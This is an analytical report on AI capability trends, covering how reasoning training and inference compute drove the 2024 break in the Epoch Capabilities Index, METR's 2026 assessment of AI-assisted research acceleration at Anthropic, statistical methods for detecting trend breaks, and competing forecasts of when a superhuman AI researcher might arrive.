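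DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct final answers and for following a required format, but not for reasoning in any particular way. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its answers grew longer and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and answer length jumped.

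Longer answers take more inference compute, the compute a model uses each time it answers. In an account that includes only training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency, the benefits of inference compute appear as efficiency gains. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a test of graduate-level science questions, although o1 had probably used less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. Across benchmarks and models, the central estimate was about ten times as much pretraining compute, with wide uncertainty.

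Users can turn extended reasoning on or off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which helps separate the effects of training from those of longer answers. Extended reasoning multiplied the number of tokens by 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reasoning training and half to extra inference compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, where half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2.

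Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* used the same data but attributed much less of the improvement to training. On a set of hard mathematics problems, training added 6 percentage points, and answers up to 30 times as long added another 28. Ord compared the models at equal answer lengths, whereas the new Claude wrote two to three times as many tokens as the old one even without extended reasoning. Ord also measured gains in percentage points rather than equivalent compute. Neither split is uniquely correct, because training enabled the model to benefit from such long answers.

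In a later analysis of OpenAI's charts, Ord found that raising a typical score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. These figures come mainly from mathematics tests and don't show how much better a new training method might do.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to counting all extra tokens as inference scaling. If a model costs $1 to run on a job that would cost $100 in human labor, and a later model costs $10 to run on a job that would cost $1,000, the later model uses more compute, but its cost relative to human labor hasn't changed. On this view, only gains that require a higher relative cost count as inference scaling. The distinction matters most for time horizons, where progress means completing longer tasks, and less for a fixed set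 of mathematics problems.

### Did the acceleration start too early?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, about five months after the best-fitting kink in the ECI. Several earlier models without native reasoning already seemed to be on the faster trend. GPT-4o scored 128.3 in May, Gemini 1.5 Pro 132.3 later that month, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 in June. If these models were part of a lasting acceleration, reasoning training can't have started it.

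One test is whether later non-reasoning models kept up with the faster trend of 15.5 points a year. Starting from Gemini 1.5 Pro's score, that trend reaches about 144 by the end of February 2025. GPT-4.5, released then without reasoning training, scored only 137.2. The reasoning model o1 had already scored 142.3 in December 2024, slightly above the trend's 141.1 for that date.

The choice of starting model affects this result. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score has an interval from 125 to 134, so the score may be too high. Growth to GPT-4.5 from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10 or 11 points a year, faster than before April 2024 but well below 15.5. Some of the spring improvement may therefore have been real, but models without reasoning training didn't sustain the full acceleration.

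Time horizons give mixed evidence. Epoch AI estimates that their growth became 40% faster in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached about 19 minutes in June, more than double the previous best of 8.6. Its October update reached 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, but these results suggest that reasoning training wasn't the only source of rapid progress on software tasks. Developers may already have been using reinforcement learning on code without training models to reason at length, but they haven't published enough to test this.

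The distinction between the two types of model also became less clear over time. The non-reasoning version of Grok 3 did so well on a mathematics test that Epoch AI, in *The promise of reasoning models*, suspected it had learned from the outputs of reasoning models. Training of this kind would raise the scores of later non-reasoning models and make the effect of reasoning training look smaller than it was.

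### What kind of break it was

The evidence doesn't establish a joint shift in 2024. Pretraining compute shows no suitable break, and no dated series tracks the supply of checkable tasks. Only efficiency shows a clear change, and part of that comes from inference compute. Release dates can't separate the remaining causes because, as Epoch AI notes, heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and visible reasoning steps all arrived within a few months of each other.

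The sequence of events best fits a break in algorithms that led developers to use more compute and data, which then helped sustain progress. Early reasoning models achieved large gains with little extra training compute, and developers then rapidly expanded reinforcement learning. That expansion also needed more suitable problems, which Epoch AI warned in May 2025 might be hard to find or generate.

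The new method explains a jump in capability better than a lasting change in slope. A one-time tenfold gain in efficiency raises the trend line but doesn't make it steeper. For faster growth to continue, developers had to keep expanding reinforcement learning, inference compute or the supply of tasks, or keep improving their methods. Epoch AI expected the growth of reinforcement-learning compute to slow to about fourfold a year once it caught up with total training compute, perhaps within a year. But Epoch AI's September 2026 update still described the reasoning frontier as advancing linearly on the ECI, so the early surge in reinforcement-learning compute probably isn't the whole explanation for the faster growth.

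The accounting equation needs a separate term for inference compute. If inference compute supplied half of an apparent tenfold efficiency gain, measured on a log scale, then training methods improved efficiency only about threefold. Ord's figures would attribute even less of the gain to training. The best description of 2024 is therefore an algorithmic break that made inference compute, an input outside the three-factor scheme, much more valuable and raised the returns to a new kind of training.

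Researchers could test this by taking one pretrained model from before 2024 and independently varying the amount of reinforcement learning, the set of checkable tasks and the permitted answer length. If most of the gain appeared only when all three increased, they could not attribute it to any single input, even if one breakthrough had led developers to combine them.

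## Which inputs changed when Anthropic's progress sped up after October 2025

In November 2026, METR evaluators who could examine Anthropic's own records concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. They also concluded that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and that most of the speedup probably came from using AI to do AI research. Outsiders studying the changes of 2024 had to reconstruct them from published scores and estimates of training compute.

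### METR's access and main result

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes 11 weeks of work, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave the evaluators figures for training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, measures of data efficiency and chip utilisation, staff numbers, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. The evaluators also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

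The main result uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds the company's internal test results and unreleased models. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On METR's chart, the trend rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). Most of the METR staff on the project thought the pace had roughly doubled, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, a wider range than the statistical interval.

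Anthropic's own estimate, which left out the newest unreleased models, was 1.7. It came from the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical report that accompanies the model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

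METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely, because research tends to have diminishing returns and much of past progress came from scaling compute. Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, and that many people shortened their forecasts after reading the assessment.

### Why faster compute growth is not the explanation

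METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Anthropic's compute figures are not public, but by a rough calculation, compute growth would have had to rise from fivefold to about 165-fold a year to add another 14 points a year. This assumes that a point on the AECI is worth about as much as a point on the ECI, and that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 9.2 points, as the Llama models suggest.

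Under the same assumptions, fivefold compute growth contributes about 6.4 points a year both before and after the break, so the contribution of everything else must have risen from 8.6 points a year to 22.6. That is a 2.6-fold increase, while the index as a whole rose 1.9 times as fast as before.

Counting all of it as algorithmic efficiency would imply that efficiency growth had jumped from about 9-fold to almost 300-fold a year. It is hard to believe that Anthropic cut the compute it needed for pretraining that quickly. More likely, newer methods and data raise scores on checkable tasks in ways that a conversion rate based on Llama's pretraining doesn't capture. In the growth accounting used for 2024, that would mean the weights on the inputs changed as well as their growth rates.

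METR's finding leaves two compute-related explanations open. One is a single unusually large training run, which could raise scores once without changing the long-run growth of compute. The other is a shift of compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which could speed up progress while total compute stayed on trend, as seems to have happened in 2024. Outsiders can't look for such a shift, but METR could because it had compute figures for each area of training.

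### How much of the speedup came from AI

Infobae reports that METR estimated, with wide uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup in October 2026. On the AECI, that would be about 11 of the extra 14 points a year. Without those 11 points, Anthropic would be gaining about 18 points a year, 1.2 times its old pace. METR thought AI's share had grown over time and that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

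The case that AI contributed to the speedup rests partly on ruling out other explanations and partly on what Anthropic's staff reported. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom made fully autonomous contributions. In informal Slack polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress.

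The gap between individual productivity and overall progress can be large, because researchers also need compute for their experiments. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that research as a whole would go twice as fast when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. If the relationship is a power law, that guess implies an exponent of 0.55:

| Productivity of researchers | Speed of research as a whole |
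|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× |
| 3.5× | 2× |
| 4× | 2.2× |
| 6× | 2.7× |
| 12× | 4× |

To supply 11 extra points a year, AI would have had to make the part of progress that doesn't come from compute about 2.3 times as fast. By this rule, that would require researchers to be four to five times as productive. METR's attribution could therefore hold even if the twelvefold figure is wrong. That figure also comes too late to explain most of the data, since a model that staff were using in October can't have helped build models that finished training in the summer.

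Similar doubts arose in the spring, when Anthropic reported that Mythos made its staff about four times as productive but that its research overall had sped up by well under a factor of two. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took the first claim to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and judged that very unlikely.

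Hiring is one alternative explanation. dprkay points out that two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5-fold to 2-fold a year. But steady hiring was part of the old trend, so it would explain an acceleration only if the company began to hire faster or to hire much better people. Another researcher favored a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

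METR sometimes disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) criticized the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public version of that report, from August, understated the acceleration.

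### The dispute over Mythos Preview

The argument about whether Anthropic's progress had sped up began in spring 2026 with one model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The gain on the ECI was equivalent to 2.86 doublings in time horizon, enough to go from 12 hours to 87. The article raised the question of whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

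Todd suggested at the time that an unusually large training run might have caused the boost, in which case it would be temporary. hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, summarizing the model's system card, reports that Anthropic agreed the trend had bent upwards but credited advances by its human researchers rather than AI.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, seemed to support Todd's suggestion. Anthropic estimated its own earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of schedule, but Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. If better research methods had produced the whole gain in Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 should have benefited from them too. dprkay argues that to cancel out such a gain, Anthropic would have had to train Opus 4.7 with much less compute than the trend implied.

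The size of the jump was uncertain. Most of the available benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and on one with the same slope as ARC-AGI, a rise from 97% to 98% counts as two points on the index. hugobowne also notes that few models and tests appear in both Anthropic's internal data and the public data, which makes it harder to put all the results on one scale.

A one-time jump could account for part of METR's result. Suppose the old trend never changed, but scores jumped 5.8 points above it halfway through the year after October 2025 and stayed that far above it. If the scores were evenly spaced in time, a line fitted with a bend at October 2025 would steepen there by about 6.5 points a year, nearly half of the 14 extra points.

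A jump alone probably doesn't explain the later scores, because those of the unreleased models keep rising too quickly. dprkay refitted the AECI data without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the scores well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. In both fits, Anthropic's progress sped up, but by less than METR's central estimate.

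There are too few models to choose confidently between a kink and a jump with a steeper slope. Two of the unreleased models share their dates with public ones, and dprkay thinks each pair came from the same pretraining run, so these models add less information than separately pretrained ones would. The slope also depends on the type of model. The Opus models were recently gaining about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. At those rates Opus would soon overtake Mythos, so at least one of the rates is probably temporary. Anthropic may have helped Opus catch up by training it on Mythos outputs, although Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos trend.

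### A late version of the 2024 break?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, posted after METR published its assessment, proposes an explanation for the speedup that doesn't involve help from AI. Anthropic may have received the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, about a year later. The 2024 break in the ECI frontier came mainly from OpenAI, whose models sped up and took the lead. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. This change is visible in the ordinary ECI, without any internal data.

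This explanation fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It also explains why nobody credited AI assistance for the break in 2024, when AI agents were much less capable. METR's finding on compute doesn't refute the explanation, because the growth of reinforcement learning hardly changed OpenAI's total training compute at first.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could already reason at length, in February 2025, eight months before the break. If reinforcement learning caused the break, the delay would have to come from the time Anthropic took to scale up the training. A late boost from reinforcement learning also doesn't explain why AI's contribution would keep growing through October 2026, as METR believes it did. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance sustained it, but public data isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

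If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic and OpenAI each sped up once and the frontier followed whichever was ahead, so the industry as a whole didn't speed up twice. Todd describes a similar effect in the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth accelerated as Anthropic's share increased.

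Public ECI scores suggest that progress accelerated less outside Anthropic. The record rose from 150.3 for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is about 21 points a year, or 1.4 times the 15.5 that Epoch AI measured after April 2024. Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model from another company, scored 169.8. Using that score instead gives about 18 points a year, or 1.1 times the earlier rate. These rates use only the first and last scores and leave out unreleased models, but the estimate of 1.9 times for Anthropic shouldn't be applied to the whole industry.

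### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removals make the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster and increase the risks that concern METR.

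The redactions obscure the causes of the acceleration more than the acceleration itself, which anyone can see in the scores of public models. No published series can establish whether data efficiency and algorithmic efficiency sped up together or one sped up while the other stayed on trend. If METR is right about training compute, compute growth did not also speed up.

The full evidence might not settle the matter either. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis.

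The AECI also covers only some of what AI systems do. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work could be slower. METR also considered the opposite error, because growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The comparison with the past is also uncertain, since the ratio of 1.9 would be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

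Counts of discoveries could provide evidence that doesn't depend on benchmarks. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, METR, August 2026) examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. The records for algorithms are the most relevant to AI research, but AI companies keep many of their training methods secret, so research at Anthropic could speed up without changing the public count. A surge in mathematical results would show that AI is useful in mathematics, but not that it helps developers build better models.

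### What AI-assisted research would do to each input

If AI does speed up research, it could eventually affect algorithms, data and compute, though at different speeds. Tests for joint shifts are meant to detect this kind of common cause.

Algorithmic efficiency should respond first. AI can write the code for experiments, run them and analyze the results, so researchers can test more ideas in the same time. Better reinforcement learning methods can go into the next model quickly. Changes to pretraining take longer to reach a finished model, and dprkay guesses the extra delay is three to six months.

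AI can also improve data by filtering text, rewriting it, and creating new tasks along with programs that check the answers. Some of this work happens outside the AI companies, at firms that supply tasks for reinforcement learning. As dprkay notes, these firms get access to a new model later than its developer does, so their contribution would arrive later too.

AI can increase training compute by writing more efficient software for the chips, which gives an early but limited gain. Raising utilisation from 35% to 45%, for example, yields 29% more compute from the same chips, or about two months of growth at fivefold a year. To keep compute growing faster, a developer needs more chips. Better models bring in revenue to buy them, as Todd points out, but chipmakers and builders need time to supply the capacity. Because of this delay, we would expect METR's finding that compute growth had not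 sped up if AI-assisted research were in its early stages, but the finding is equally consistent with an algorithmic advance made by people.

AI assistance also uses compute that could otherwise go to training or experiments. According to dprkay's reading of an OpenAI chart, OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use doubled their spending on it between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, dprkay expects that it can double only a few more times before becoming unaffordable, unless researchers find ways to use fewer tokens.

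METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would seriously limit Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Hiring more people or adopting a new training method can raise the pace once, but AI assistance becomes more useful as the models improve, so it could steepen a trend gradually instead of bending it at one date. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. If so, a line with a single kink in October 2025 would average the slower and faster months, and its slope would be too low for the most recent ones.

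## Forecasting after a break and watching for the next one

A forecaster who believes that progress changed pace in October 2025 has about a year of scores from the new period and several years from the old one. An estimate of the current pace from the new scores alone is noisy because there are few of them. Adding older scores reduces the noise but biases the estimate towards a pace that may no longer apply.

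### How much old data to keep

Economists face the same choice. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that the best forecast can include data from before a break, because a small bias may do less harm than a large random error. The simplest case is a series of growth rates whose average shifts by d. With n observations since the shift and a typical error of σ in each, the expected squared error is smallest when older observations make up this share of the sample:

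σ² / (2nd²)

If the break shifted the growth rate by half the typical error of a single observation, a forecaster with four observations since the break should add four from before it. This cuts the expected squared error of the estimated growth rate by a quarter. With 16 observations since the break, older data should make up only an eighth of the data used.

The formula requires the date and size of the break, which forecasters rarely know. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore also considered methods that don't need them. One is to hold back the latest observations and choose the starting date that would have predicted them best. Another is to make a forecast from each plausible starting date and average the results, equally or with more weight on those that have predicted well. Averaging suits AI data because the interval for a break date can be more than a year wide.

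The starting date matters a lot when forecasting from the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. Epoch AI made the first forecast in this table, and the others come from fitting lines to fewer of the same scores.

| First model included | Records | Slope, points a year | Standard error of slope | Forecast for 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 13 | 14.2 | 0.6 | 168.0 |
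| o3-pro, June 2025 | 9 | 15.8 | 1.2 | 169.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 170.4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 4 | 18.6 | 4.5 | 171.1 |

The equally weighted average of the four forecasts is 169.7. The actual record was 173.4, so all four forecasts were too low, and the one from the shortest window came closest. Four records are still not a good basis for a forecast, because dropping one more model cuts the slope from 18.6 points a year to 15.0.

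### How long each kind of break lasts

A one-off efficiency gain raises the trend line without changing its slope, so the forecaster should move every later milestone earlier by the same amount. At 14.2 points a year, a five-point jump brings each milestone forward by about four months.

Faster compute growth steepens the line, but only for as long as developers can find the money, chips and power. If these limit a developer to 100 times its present training compute, it would reach the limit in 2.9 years at fivefold annual growth and in 2.2 years at eightfold growth. The forecast should then be a fast period followed by a slow one.

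A joint shift continues at full pace only until one of its inputs runs short. If compute can keep up its new pace for three years, algorithmic research for two and the supply of checkable tasks for one, a forecast can safely assume the full new growth rate only for the first year. How much growth slows after that depends on whether the other inputs can substitute for new tasks. METR's tentative view that nothing would seriously limit Anthropic's progress for 12 months gives some support to a one-year forecast at the new pace, but very little to a three-year one.

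### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if compute stopped growing so fast. Becker works at METR. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. In the long run this gives

growth of time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

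Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms, λ is how much extra experiments help research, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Because compute drives both terms, halving its growth also halves the growth of time horizons, and better algorithms can't make up for the slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In each family, the time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after an adjustment for models with a poor balance of parameters and data. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

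In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute grows at about its usual rate until 2028 and then slows. Under those projections, the model forecasts that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would reach that horizon seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If a horizon that doubles every seven months starts to double every 14, a milestone two doublings away comes 14 months late, and one six doublings away comes 42 months late.

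These dates assume that horizons keep doubling every seven months, but horizons have since grown faster, so the delays are more useful than the years. The model also assumes that compute, not labor, limits algorithmic research, which rules out a large speedup from AI researchers. METR found that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which fits the model only if Anthropic's compute for experiments grew faster.

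### Testing the trend in autumn 2026

Epoch AI's September trend can be tested against later scores because it was public before they arrived. Its forecast for 12 November was 168.0, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 173.4, just inside the upper end of the interval, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 169.8, about two points above the trend.

Whether Fable 5.2 counts as a surprise depends on which errors the interval allows for. Epoch AI refitted the trend on 500 resampled versions of the index, so its interval also covers uncertainty in the scores. An ordinary regression on the 13 published scores gives a much narrower range, about 165.5 to 170.5, and Fable 5.2 falls well outside it. Epoch AI's interval is the better choice because errors in the scale can push several recent models up or down together.

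A model's ECI score can change after it is published. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported scores of 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. By 1 September, Epoch AI had Opus 5 at 161.6 and Fable 5 at 162.5, with GPT-5.6 Sol behind both at 161.1. Two fixed scores anchor the index, but new results can still stretch the scale above GPT-5's 150. If refits between September and November raised recent models' scores by another two points, more than a third of Fable 5.2's 5.4-point lead over the trend would disappear.

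A fair test would therefore take the November version of the index, leave out the models released since September, refit the trend and compare the new scores with the refitted trend. The forecaster should also look at other measures. In spring 2026, Todd noted that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend for 50% time horizons but about on trend at 80% reliability. Fable 5.2's lead is also uneven. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it beat Gemini 4 Carbon by 69.9% to 61.2% on a coding benchmark but trailed it by 51.4% to 53.9% on a test of business workflows.

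### Adding up small surprises

Judging each model separately wastes information, since five scores slightly above a trend may mean more than one score far above it. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control, adds up the surprises:

S_new = max(0, S_old + z − k)

Here z is the latest forecast error divided by its standard deviation. The allowance k, often 0.5, keeps ordinary noise from building up in the sum. The forecaster resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold.

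A lower threshold catches changes earlier but gives more false alarms. This table uses a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed errors and assumes a new record every 53 days, the average in Epoch AI's reasoning series. The delay is for an upward shift of one standard deviation.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|
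| 2 | 6 years | 8 months |
| 3 | 17 years | 11 months |
| 4 | 49 years | 14 months |
| 5 | 136 years | 18 months |

Factories often use thresholds of 4 or 5 because they take measurements constantly and can't stop production for every false alarm. AI records are so infrequent that a threshold of 2 or 3 makes more sense. A change in slope is easier to detect than the table suggests, because the errors keep growing.

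The errors relative to the 12 November forecast are 1.8 points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 5.4 points for Fable 5.2. If the standard deviation is 1.4 points, as the ordinary regression implies, the sum reaches 4.1 and sets off an alarm at any of the first three thresholds. If it is 2.9 points, as Epoch AI's interval implies, the sum reaches only 1.5. A third high score wouldn't necessarily resolve this, since all three scores could share the same error in the scale.

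Bayesian online change detection gives the probability of a break instead of an alarm. In the version Adams and MacKay published in 2007, the forecaster assigns a probability to each possible time since the last break. When a new score arrives, the forecaster raises the probability of the times under which that score was likely, and reserves a small share of the total probability for a break that has just happened.

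Suppose breaks occur once every four years and records arrive seven times a year, so the chance of a break at any given record is 1 in 28, or 3.6%. Suppose also that scores just after a break are spread around the old forecast with a standard deviation of six points. Fable 5.2's score then raises the probability of a break to about 49% with the regression's narrow errors, but only to about 7% with errors as wide as Epoch AI's. Both figures allow for occasional large errors. The forecaster must still decide how high the probability has to be before changing the forecast, which means trading false alarms against delay.

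### Three paths from 173.4

The next year of scores should show what kind of change, if any, Fable 5.2 represents. It could be a temporary lead, after which the frontier returns to the old line. It could be a lasting jump, with progress continuing from the higher level at the old slope. Or it could be an early point on a line twice as steep, like the one METR measured inside Anthropic.

| Path | 12 February 2027 | 12 May 2027 | 12 November 2027 |
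|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old line | 171.6 | 175.0 | 182 |
| Old slope from the new level | 177.0 | 180.4 | 188 |
| Double the old slope | 180.6 | 187.5 | 202 |

On the old line, the expected score doesn't pass 173.4 again until about the end of March 2027. Several months without a new record would therefore suggest a temporary lead, although developers could cause the same gap by delaying releases. The steeper path is only about four points above the middle one in February, which is too small a difference for one model's score to tell them apart, but the difference grows to seven points by May.

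Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% reliability. If the rule held across the 20 points between the lowest and highest paths, the time horizon on the highest path would be 16 times as long as on the lowest. Averaging the three paths would give an ECI score of about 191, which matches none of them. Reporting all three with probabilities, and revising those probabilities as new models arrive, is more useful.

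### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, updated its forecasts repeatedly in 2026. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

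METR's report on Anthropic then caused a much larger revision. In November, all the forecasters in the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Eli Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They tried several ways of extending this and related trends:

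| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste (skill in choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing productivity gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only model runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

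The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence, including a single year at a single company. The last method is also the least secure. In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave a less than 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. Discarding the runs that failed to match it leaves only the extreme ones, which may have sped up for different reasons than Anthropic did. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They tried to find out what their model had got wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

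Some forecasts assume that the rate of progress will keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If the ECI slope started at twice its old value and doubled again over the following year, the record would reach about 214 by November 2027, compared with 202 if the slope stayed constant.

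### The critics' replies

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people were revising their forecasts too quickly. One objection is that going from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability in everything else may require data from fields outside AI, which take time to collect. METR measured the speed of AI research, so its report shouldn't change the minds of people who expected a bottleneck at the later step.

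Tadepalli also argues that compute for experiments probably grew faster than its old trend. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

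A follow-up by Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the speedup below 50%, compared with METR's 80%. It uses Greenblatt's rule that software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labor and compute rise in the same proportion, labor accounts for 55% of their combined effect on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% would leave AI labor with about 44% of the speedup. AI could still be the reason Anthropic expanded its experiments, but the speedup would then last only as long as the company could keep adding compute. Public data can't settle this, because Anthropic hasn't published its experimental compute.

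Tadepalli argues that staff reports of huge productivity gains also have implausible implications. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies the best current AI makes labor only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Those figures measure the gain over GPT-5.2, so they leave out the help AI was already giving before December 2025.

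Naam questions whether benchmarks are much of a guide to research at all. On real tasks inside AI companies, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for flawed tasks, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons inferred from the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A constant gap of that size would delay a forecast by only five or six doublings, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the forecast slope wrong as well.

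The redactions limited what either side could show. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who said METR's report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Zvi's position in *Quickly, There's No Time* was between the two camps. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.
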